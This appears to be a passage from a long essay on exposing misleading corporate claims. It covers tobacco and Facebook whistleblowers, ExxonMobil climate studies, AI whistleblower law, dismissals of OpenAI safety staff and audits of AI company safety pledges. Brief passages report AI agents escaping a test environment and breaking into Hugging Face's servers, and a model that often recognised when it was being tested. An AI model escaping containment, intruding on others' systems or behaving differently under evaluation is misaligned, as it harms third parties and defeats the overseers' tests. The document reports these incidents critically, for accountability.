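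Williams, a smoker, had heart surgery the next year and sought compensation. Brown & Williamson got a court order forbidding him to discuss the papers. In 1994 he gave them to Richard Scruggs, a lawyer working on Mississippi's lawsuit to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Copies reached Congress and *The New York Times*. The newspaper began reporting on them in May, three weeks after the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In one of the papers, from 1963, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer had written that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

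That same month, someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent a box of the documents to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Brown & Williamson sued the university to get them back and lost, and in July 1995 the university put them online. By calling the papers stolen property, the company had in effect confirmed that they were genuine. This mattered because Williams was easy to attack. He had broken his duty of confidentiality and asked for money, and Scruggs later helped him buy a house.

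Jeffrey Wigand could explain what such documents meant. He had been Brown & Williamson's head of research from 1989 until the company fired him in 1993, and he had signed a confidentiality agreement to keep his severance benefits. In 1995 he recorded an interview for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. CBS had not signed the agreement, but it held the interview back because its lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson would sue the network for inducing Wigand to break it.

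Wigand testified in the Mississippi case that November, although a Kentucky court had ordered him not to reveal company secrets. He said that the company's chief executive had lied to Congress about nicotine and that a company lawyer had altered the record of a scientific meeting. *The Wall Street Journal* published the testimony in January 1996, and CBS broadcast the full interview soon after. Brown & Williamson sued Wigand, then dropped the case in 1997 as part of a wider settlement.

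The largest release came from a lawsuit that Minnesota and a health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, filed against the tobacco industry in 1994. Obtaining the industry's documents was a central aim of the suit. The companies tried to withhold many papers as confidential communications with their lawyers. American courts protect such communications unless the client used the lawyer to further a crime or fraud. The Minnesota courts applied that exception and ordered the release of about 39,000 documents, and in April 1998 the US Supreme Court declined to block the release.

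The following month, before the jury reached a verdict, the companies settled for more than $6bn. They also agreed to give the public access to the tens of millions of pages of documents from the case, in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England. A national settlement later that year required them to put documents online. UCSF built these into a searchable archive that now holds more than 14 million tobacco industry documents, and researchers have used it to work out what the companies knew and when.

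The settlement could easily have kept the documents secret. Companies often pay more for silence, and a plaintiff who only wants money has little reason to refuse. Even with this success, the settlement came 44 years after the industry's "Frank Statement" to smokers. The chance of exposure (p in the deterrence condition) had been low for so long that most of the executives who signed the statement never faced the consequences.

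### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen's documents reached regulators much faster. Haugen, a product manager who had worked on political misinformation at Facebook, left the company in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion. *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them that September, and on 5 October she testified before the US Senate. She later spoke to the British and European parliaments.

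Her lawyers also sent at least eight complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what American companies tell investors. No federal whistleblower law specifically covered the harm a social network might do to teenagers, but federal law protected people who told the SEC that a company had misled its investors. The complaints therefore compared Facebook's public statements with its private research. This gave Haugen legal protection and the SEC something it had the power to investigate, although investors were not her main concern.

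Haugen's lawyers gave Congress redacted copies of the documents, which a group of news organisations then obtained. In November 2021, several state attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people, and in 2023 more than 40 attorneys general sued its owner, Meta, formerly Facebook. The lawsuits were only partly due to Haugen's documents, since the states also gathered their own evidence, but the documents gave investigators a good idea of what to ask for.

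### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred employees from mentioning that it existed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2m at risk.

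After the news site Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. Even if the company never took back a share, the threat could have kept former employees quiet, and nobody can count the criticisms they withheld. Sayidali and colleagues say that OpenAI backed down because of media coverage and that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

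In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public if these channels failed. They accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets.

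That summer, US senators pointed out in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict rules against retaliation and channels for whistleblowers. They asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself.

### Whom the law protects

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, came into force in January 2026. In the European Union, the existing Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The United States still has no federal whistleblower law specifically for people who work in AI, though senators have proposed one.

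| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, general protection | All employees of developers of the most advanced models | Violations of SB 53 | Managers with authority over the problem, the state attorney general, federal authorities |
| SB 53, extra protection | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken | The same |
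| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, public authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could allow theft of advanced AI, and failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |

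Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* explains that the law's general protection includes reports that a company has made false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But an employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule is protected only if handling such risks is part of their job, so an engineer on another team who reports the same danger is not protected.

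The danger must also have the potential to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn in damage. The definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so an employee alarmed by a legal military use of a model could not rely on this part of the law.

It is not even clear who gets the extra protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the group's scope ambiguous and notes that the law covers only employees whose contracts come under Californian law. Transformer suggests a good lawyer could argue that some contractors qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted.

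SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel for these concerns. Directors and officers must receive summaries every quarter, unless the complaint is about them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). This makes it harder for senior people to say later that nobody told them. The law firm says covered employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the remedies are much weaker, with no compensatory or punitive damages, and predicts long disputes over what a court can award.

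The EU's rules cover more people. Whistleblowers need only have had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true, and an employer that punishes someone for whistleblowing must prove that it acted for a reason other than the report. Whistleblowers can go public if they have reported to the authorities and no appropriate action has followed, normally within three months, or at once if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. The main limit is that they must be reporting a breach. But because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, ignoring such a risk may itself be a breach.

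The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would go further than SB 53 in most respects. Under the bill, a fired whistleblower could get their job back with double the lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration. An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a jury if the department had not decided within 180 days.

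The bill also borrows the rules of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer then loses unless it can show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This helps employees because employers usually hold most of the evidence about why they dismissed someone.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the National Whistleblower Center among 22 groups backing the bill. The bill had not moved beyond its first committee by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, two of its sponsors proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. None of these proposals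 had become law by early December 2026.

Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to strengthen the proposals, and they use a recent accident to show the gap in whistleblower protection. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and told a government agency.

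Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter to OpenAI from 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention the warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter from one of the lawmakers.

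### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, quotes OpenAI as saying that the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).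 OpenAI did not publish the details.

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, the researchers denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of GPT-6 Astra to the news site The Information, and said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

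According to reports later that month, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. Constantin says all three deny passing company secrets to outsiders.

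The public evidence does not settle who is right. Leakers use disappearing messages, but so do people who want privacy. The researchers' roles in the investigation make retaliation plausible, but they also gave these employees unusual access to sensitive material, so a company looking for a leak would have reason to look at them. OpenAI could support its account by letting an independent person examine the evidence and publish a conclusion, even if the messages had to stay secret.

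An earlier case had the same difficulty. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her concerns.

SB 53 might offer the three researchers only limited help. People who investigate AI incidents may well qualify for its extra protection, and it covers warnings they gave to managers with the authority to act. But METR and Redwood Research are not among the permitted recipients, so the law would not normally protect an employee fired for telling them about a danger. The proposed federal law has the same gap.

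### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have better reasons for secrecy than cigarette companies had. A memo about nicotine could embarrass Brown & Williamson but not help anyone build a weapon. A detailed account of how a model evades its monitors might help an attacker, and stolen model files could give a criminal or a foreign government a powerful system without its safeguards. Spying is also a real threat. According to Free Press Journal, the dismissals at OpenAI followed the arrest of an engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

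Companies also have a commercial interest in keeping their designs from competitors, and staff might stop writing down their doubts if they could not trust one another to keep half-finished work confidential. These are good reasons to restrict the release of technical details, but they do not justify forbidding criticism, as OpenAI's exit agreements did, because a former employee can criticise a company using only public information.

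A leaked document can also mislead. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* quoted an internal Facebook slide that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure referred only to girls who already had such issues. It added that among girls struggling with each of the slide's 11 other subjects, including loneliness and anxiety, more said Instagram made things better than said it made them worse. The correction was fair, and readers could not have made it from the slide alone. But Facebook published the research only after the leak. A company can usually correct a misleading leak by releasing more of the document, but outsiders cannot use records they have never seen to correct a company's misleading public statements.

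Whistleblower laws deal with the security problem mainly by limiting who may receive the information. A report to an attorney general is less likely than a social media post to help a thief. But officials may do nothing, and then the public will not find out. The EU's approach seems the better compromise, because it sends most reports to the authorities first but lets the whistleblower go public if the authorities fail to act.

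Other industries also use independent auditors, who inspect confidential records and publish their conclusions but not the records. METR did something similar after the Hugging Face break-in, when it released a detailed report in late August. Auditors can protect real secrets and check whether a document is misleading out of context, but they depend on the company for access and on its employees for candid answers. In their letter, the three dismissed researchers said they feared OpenAI would use their firing to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

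## Showing that a safety claim is false

A leaked memo rarely proves on its own that a company misled the public. Company files contain many worries, guesses and disagreements, so a critic searching thousands of pages can find an alarming sentence. To make a convincing case, the critic has to compare the company's claim with its records, its conduct or the results of a new test, using a method that would have supported the claim if it were accurate.

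### Comparing public statements with private knowledge

An internal-external comparison sets what a company said in public against what its own records show it knew at the time. The best-known example concerns the oil company ExxonMobil. When journalists published some of its internal papers on climate change in 2015, ExxonMobil accused them of cherry-picking, put documents online itself, and said, "Read all of these documents and make up your own mind."

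For *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, the Harvard researchers Supran and Oreskes (2017) collected 187 documents, including 36 advertorials (paid advertisements written like opinion articles) from *The New York Times*. Most of the scientific publications in the collection came from a list that ExxonMobil had offered in its own defence.

One of the two researchers coded every document, marking the passages that accepted or doubted that climate change is real and caused by people, then giving the whole document a position. As a check, both separately coded a random 36 documents, and they agreed on the overall position 89% of the time.

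Doubt is not dishonest when the science is uncertain, so they excused doubts about whether the world was warming until 1990, and doubts about whether people were the cause until 1995. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, first reached each conclusion in those years.

| Type of document | Number that took a position | Accepted human-caused warming | Doubted it, with no excuse |
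|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 47 of 72 | 83% | 2% |
| Internal papers | 20 of 32 | 80% | 5% at most |
| Other publications, such as speeches | 35 of 47 | 66% | 17% |
| Advertorials | 26 of 36 | 12% | 81% |

The percentages cover only documents that took a position, and the rest were mixed or expressed excusable doubt. A typical advertorial from 1997 said "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play" in warming, two years after the IPCC found a human influence.

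ExxonMobil said in its defence that it had never hidden its research. Supran and Oreskes agree, and credit its scientists with contributing to the field. But half of the company's peer-reviewed papers had been cited no more than 21 times, whereas its advertorials appeared in a newspaper with millions of readers.

The 80% figure for internal papers depends heavily on the rule about excusable doubt, because almost all of those papers date from before 1990. Without the rule, only 17% plainly accepted human-caused warming, 61% were mixed and 22% expressed doubt. A 1982 briefing, for example, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.3 to 3.1°C, but also said there was "no unambiguous scientific evidence" of warming so far. The 80% figure therefore makes Exxon's staff sound more certain than they were. A more accurate charge is that they privately discussed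 both the likely warming and the uncertainties, while the advertorials mostly presented the uncertainties. Dropping the rule makes less difference to the figures for the other types of document.

Some of the advertorials also misused evidence, which is easier to prove than a slant. One from 2000, "Unsettled Science", used the oceanographer Lloyd Keigwin's reconstruction of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea. Keigwin called this use "very misleading", because one stretch of ocean does not represent the whole planet.

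### ExxonMobil's criticisms

ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University, to review the study, then filed her review in a Texas court as part of its response to climate lawsuits. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* summarises her objections. Neuendorf wrote that coders should ideally not know what a study is trying to find out, but here the researchers had done the coding themselves. Two years before the study came out, Oreskes had also said on Twitter that "of course" Exxon had deliberately misled the public. Neuendorf also objected that the study treated Exxon and Mobil as one company, although they did not merge until 1999, and that counting statements cannot show how they affected readers.

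In 2020 an ExxonMobil vice president, Vijay Swarup, repeated the point about the merger in the journal that had published the study. He also complained that the researchers had examined less than 3% of the company's advertorials, from a collection compiled by the campaign group Greenpeace. This account comes from *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, published by Inside Climate News, which had a stake in the dispute because it had released many of the internal papers.

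The objection about the merger was a good one, because the internal papers were mostly Exxon's but the advertorials from before 1999 were Mobil's. Part of the contrast was therefore between two companies. Supran and Oreskes answered the objection with new evidence in their *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020). A Mobil report from 1983 noted "considerable scientific uncertainty" about global warming, but also warned that the sea could flood many coastal cities and that governments might restrict fossil fuels. So Mobil knew about the risk years before it paid for advertisements that cast doubt on it.

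In an addendum published the same year, Supran and Oreskes also addressed the complaint about the sample by searching 1,448 advertisements. They found 61 that took a position on whether people were warming the planet. Of those from 1989 to 2004, the period of the original study, 72% expressed doubt, compared with 51% across all years. The share in the Greenpeace collection was therefore somewhat too high, but most of the advertorials from the period that took a position did express doubt.

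The objection about coders still stands. Research assistants helped to discard irrelevant advertisements for the addendum, but the two researchers again judged the positions themselves. Their high rate of agreement does not rule out bias, because two people with the same opinion may make the same mistakes. But they published the quotations behind every judgement, so ExxonMobil could have paid neutral coders to repeat the work. The researchers point out that Swarup did not challenge any of their findings about the original 187 documents.

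Each side also attacked the other's funding. ExxonMobil said the researchers were motivated by money. Oreskes and Supran (2017) denied this in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, saying that Oreskes had done the work as a Harvard professor with no extra pay. The Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity, had helped to pay for the study. The researchers dismissed Neuendorf as an expert for hire whose review had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. But being paid does not weaken Neuendorf's point about the coders.

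### How accurate Exxon's forecasts were

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested the company's numerical projections rather than its statements. They found 16 projections of future temperature in 12 company documents written between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists had produced 12 of the projections with their own models, usually with academics, and had taken the other four from outside research.

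The researchers compared each projected rate of warming with the rate measured between the document's publication and 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if the difference was within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections passed, or 63%. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same forecast, and counting each forecast once raised the pass rate to 10 of 12, or 83%. In a second test, which allowed for wrong guesses about future greenhouse gas levels, the pass rate was 75% with either way of counting.

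They also gave each projection a skill score, which shows how much better it did than simply assuming that temperatures would not change:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of assuming no change)

If a forecast of no change is off by 0.5°C and the projection is off by 0.15°C, the skill score is 70%. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one less accurate than the no-change forecast scores below zero. Exxon's projections averaged 67%, and those from its own models averaged 72%. The forecasts NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

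The pass rate favours vague forecasts, since a projection with a wide margin of error is harder to get wrong. Hindsight is a bigger problem, because nobody reading Exxon's 1982 projection that year could have known it would prove accurate, and a lucky guess would have received the same score. It matters more that the company's projections closely matched those of university and government scientists, so its executives had little reason to think their own staff were mistaken. Yet in 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that there was not enough scientific understanding "to make reasonable predictions". Company scientists had by then been reporting predictions for more than 20 years, some of them in public journals.

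A similar study of an AI company would require its internal documents. Comparing public documents, as with OpenAI's launch post and safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, can only reveal problems the company chose to disclose.

### Auditing promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept these commitments.

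The research team broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. One was whether a company restricts access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A thief could use them to run a copy of the model. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only material the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

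| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual scores average 17%.) Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real power. The best area was watermarking, which helps people recognise AI-generated sound and images. The average there was 92%, but companies that make no such material automatically got full marks.

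The audit's main weakness is that it could score only public information. A zero means that the researchers found no evidence that a company had kept a commitment, but the company may have kept it without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish information, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against thieves. Apple's score of 13% is therefore better evidence that it disclosed little than that it was dishonest.

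The audit's exclusion of news reports and leaks can also make a company look better than it is. OpenAI got the point for advancing AI safety research, and Kahn's report about the Superalignment team's missing computing power did not count against it. OpenAI probably deserved the point anyway, because it had published safety research and the commitment did not say how much was enough. Because of that vagueness, Wang and colleagues want future commitments to specify what would count as keeping them. They also suggest that companies report after six months on what they have done.

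Newer promises have the same problem. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, 12 companies published safety frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced AI models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the AI risk organisation SaferAI graded these against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that copied the best practice of all its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. The researchers found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them.

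The most prominent ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

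These grades are harder to check than the White House scores. Seven experts each decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute published their average grades but not the individual ones, so outsiders can read the evidence but can't reproduce the grades. The two rankings also differ on whether OpenAI or Anthropic comes first, which is unsurprising because one counts documented promises and the other relies on experts' broader judgments of safety practices.

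The institute also campaigns, and it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. In 2021 it received a very large cryptocurrency donation from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The panel includes the founder of Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. The indicators include whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could be honest about its products and still lose marks on both. The index is a reasonable guide to what a group of worried experts thinks of each company, but a low grade does not show that the company said anything false.

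According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable. A company can openly withdraw a promise without lying, and may have a good reason to, but customers, employees or politicians who relied on the old promise may not notice the new wording.

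Some groups therefore monitor companies continuously. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Watchtower, an online tracker of changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. The group reports that companies tend not to keep commitments that would delay a release, and accuses OpenAI of evading its own rules with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026.

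ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* compares company leaders' statements with their conduct. One entry contrasts Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's warnings about large-scale destruction with lobbying against the enforcement of AI safety standards in California. Such collections are a useful source of leads, but they include only inconsistencies, so readers cannot tell how typical these are. Supran and Oreskes avoided this problem by also counting the documents that favoured ExxonMobil. Some of the contradictions in *Artificial Guarantees* are also debatable, since a person can believe that a risk is serious and still think a particular law is a bad way to reduce it.

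### Repeating a company's test

Outsiders can sometimes check a company's claim about a product, without seeing any company records, by rerunning the test that the claim is based on. They need the product, the test and enough detail about how the company ran it.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, a model it had not yet released, had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. No other model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI, the research group that created FrontierMath, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. OpenAI's claim was about ability, but safety claims can be tested in the same way.

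The gap was too big to be chance, but it did not show that OpenAI had invented its result. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more computing power or better tools, and the two scores came from different versions of the question set. OpenAI's original chart had also included a lower score, close to Epoch AI's, for o3 with less computing power. The new test did show that customers were getting a much weaker model than the headline figure implied. Epoch AI was not fully independent of OpenAI, which had paid for the creation of FrontierMath. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have disclosed this funding more openly.

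Testing can disprove a safety claim more easily than it can confirm one. If a company says that its model never breaks a certain rule, one genuine violation under the same conditions disproves the claim. If it says that the model breaks the rule at most once in 100 attempts, the tester needs more evidence. Ten violations in 300 attempts would be convincing, because a model with a 1% violation rate would produce ten or more only about one time in 1,000. But no violations in 300 attempts would only just support the claim, because a model with that same 1% rate would produce this result about 5% of the time.

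These calculations assume that the outsider uses the same mix of requests as the company. Testers who choose the most dangerous requests will find more failures, so their failure rate cannot be compared with a company's figure for ordinary use. The company may also have changed the model since its test, or added safeguards to its consumer product that are missing from the developer version a tester uses.

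If a model can recognise a test, as GPT-6 Astra often did, a good result from an independent laboratory may be as misleading as one from the company. A bad result is still informative, because the model failed even though it had a chance to notice that it was being tested.

### When nobody knows the truth yet

Much about advanced AI is unsettled, so critics who call a claim misinformation may only be saying that they disagree with it. Exxon's critics could point to the dates when the IPCC reached its conclusions. There is no comparable scientific finding on whether superintelligence would be safe, so there is no date after which doubt or confidence became unreasonable.

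Baum replies that a statement can be false before anyone can show that it is. This is logically sound, and it explains why someone might want to prepare for misinformation before the evidence is available. A society that waits for proof that superintelligence is dangerous may get that proof too late.

If campaigners used the word "misinformation" for claims still under open debate, each side would apply it to the other, because nobody yet knows which side it fits. Companies could describe warnings of catastrophe as misinformation that will one day be exposed. The public might also take the word less seriously when campaigners had caught a company in a plain falsehood.

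A better approach is to sort statements by what would prove them false, and when.

| Statement | What would prove it false | When |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested this model before release" | Test records, or testimony from the people said to have done the testing | Now |
| "Our model broke the rules in 0% of tests" | The original results, or a violation when someone repeats the tests | Now, with access |
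| "No AI system has ever tried to evade human oversight" | One documented case | Now |
| "Experts agree that AI poses no risk of extinction" | A survey of experts | Now |
| "We will spend a fifth of our computing power on safety" | Records of how the company used its computers | At the deadline, or once the company can no longer meet it |
| "We will not release a model that crosses this danger level" | The release of such a model | On release, if the level is measurable |
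| "There is a 1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe" | No single event, though critics can test the reasoning | Perhaps never |
| "Superintelligence will be safe" | A superintelligence that causes serious harm | Only after someone builds it |
| "Superintelligence will certainly kill everyone" | A superintelligence that does not | Only after someone builds it |

The public cannot always check a claim about the present. The company may be the only one with the test records, and it can make the first statement truthfully after a single afternoon of testing. A critic would learn more by asking what the company tested for, who did the testing, how long it took and what they found. Campaigners later protested against Google DeepMind over a promise about this kind of testing and disclosure.

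Some claims about open questions can also be checked. Nobody can yet disprove "superintelligence will be safe", but if a company says "our research shows that superintelligence will be safe", others can check whether that research exists.

Comparing a company's internal and public statements can show that it misled people even if the underlying question is never resolved. Suppose an AI company's own safety staff put the chance of losing control of a planned system at 10%, and the company told the public that the risk was negligible. The company would be misleading people about what it believed, whether or not the system later caused harm. A critic would need to show that the 10% was the company's considered view and not one employee's guess, which is why Supran and Oreskes examined every internal paper they could find instead of quoting the most alarming one.

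## Making misleading claims costly to a company's reputation and business

Proof that a company misled the public harms the company only when people it depends on change their behaviour in response, for example when customers buy elsewhere or engineers leave. This harm is the reputational loss, R, in the deterrence condition.

### Four groups a company depends on

In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum lists customers, employees and investors among the people whose opinion matters to an AI company, along with the citizens and governments that might regulate it. Suppliers matter too, including the advertising agencies that write a company's messages and the universities that give it credibility.

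Campaigners usually reach customers through boycotts and the news coverage that boycotts attract. AI developers sell to businesses as well as to the public, and a bank or hospital has leverage that an individual subscriber lacks, because it can refuse to sign a contract until it sees test results.

Campaigners reach staff through petitions, open letters and appeals to colleagues, and staff can also organise themselves. Experienced AI researchers are scarce and can find another job quickly, so a threat to leave puts more pressure on an AI company than it would have put on a cigarette company. Staff can use this leverage without disclosing secrets.

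Investors can sell their shares, which campaigners call divestment, or keep them and vote against the management.

Some campaigners target a company's suppliers, because suppliers have their own reputations to protect. Clean Creatives, an American campaign, asks advertising and public relations agencies to pledge not to work for fossil fuel companies. In 2024, four agencies owned by the French advertising group Havas lost their certification as socially responsible businesses, or "B Corps", after Havas took on work for Shell. This approach may be less effective against AI developers, because several of their most important suppliers, which provide chips and cloud computing, have invested in them and profit from their growth.

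### Warning politicians about fact-checkers

The best-known experiment on whether the threat of exposure makes people more accurate involved politicians. *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2014) studied 1,169 state legislators in nine US states where PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, had a local partner.

In the months before the November 2012 election, the researchers sent one randomly chosen group three letters about the damage a bad rating could do to a politician's reputation and chances of re-election. The letters included examples of PolitiFact's worst rating, "pants on fire". A second group received letters that mentioned only a study of politicians' accuracy, to test whether people become more careful simply because someone is watching. A third group received nothing. The last two groups did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

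| What happened before the election | Warned | Not warned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact rated a statement "half true" or worse | 1.0% (4 legislators) | 1.8% (14) | 0.125 |
| An article or blog post questioned a claim | 0.3% (1) | 1.0% (8) | 0.042 |
| Either | 1.3% (5) | 2.8% (22) | 0.028 |

The warning appears to have halved the risk of public criticism, but the numbers are very small. Five of the warned legislators attracted criticism, compared with the 11 or so who would have done so at the same rate as the others. The p-values also count only differences in the direction the researchers expected. Counting both directions would roughly double the last one to 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

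The experiment also measured criticism of legislators, not how many false statements they made, because nobody could check everything that 1,169 people said. Baum's claim that the warned legislators were less likely to make false statements therefore goes further than the evidence. They may have made just as many where journalists were less likely to notice.

Nyhan and Reifler checked whether the warned legislators had simply said less, and found no significant difference in news coverage or in the number of pages on the legislators' websites. These measures are crude, however, and a later study in Italy reached a different conclusion.

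In *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) examined the effects of real fact-checks. They worked with Pagella Politica, Italy's main political fact-checking organisation, and tracked every public statement 55 members of parliament made to news agencies over 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, they randomly chose one politician who had said something incorrect the week before. Pagella Politica then published a fact-check of one of that politician's incorrect statements and tagged the politician on Twitter.

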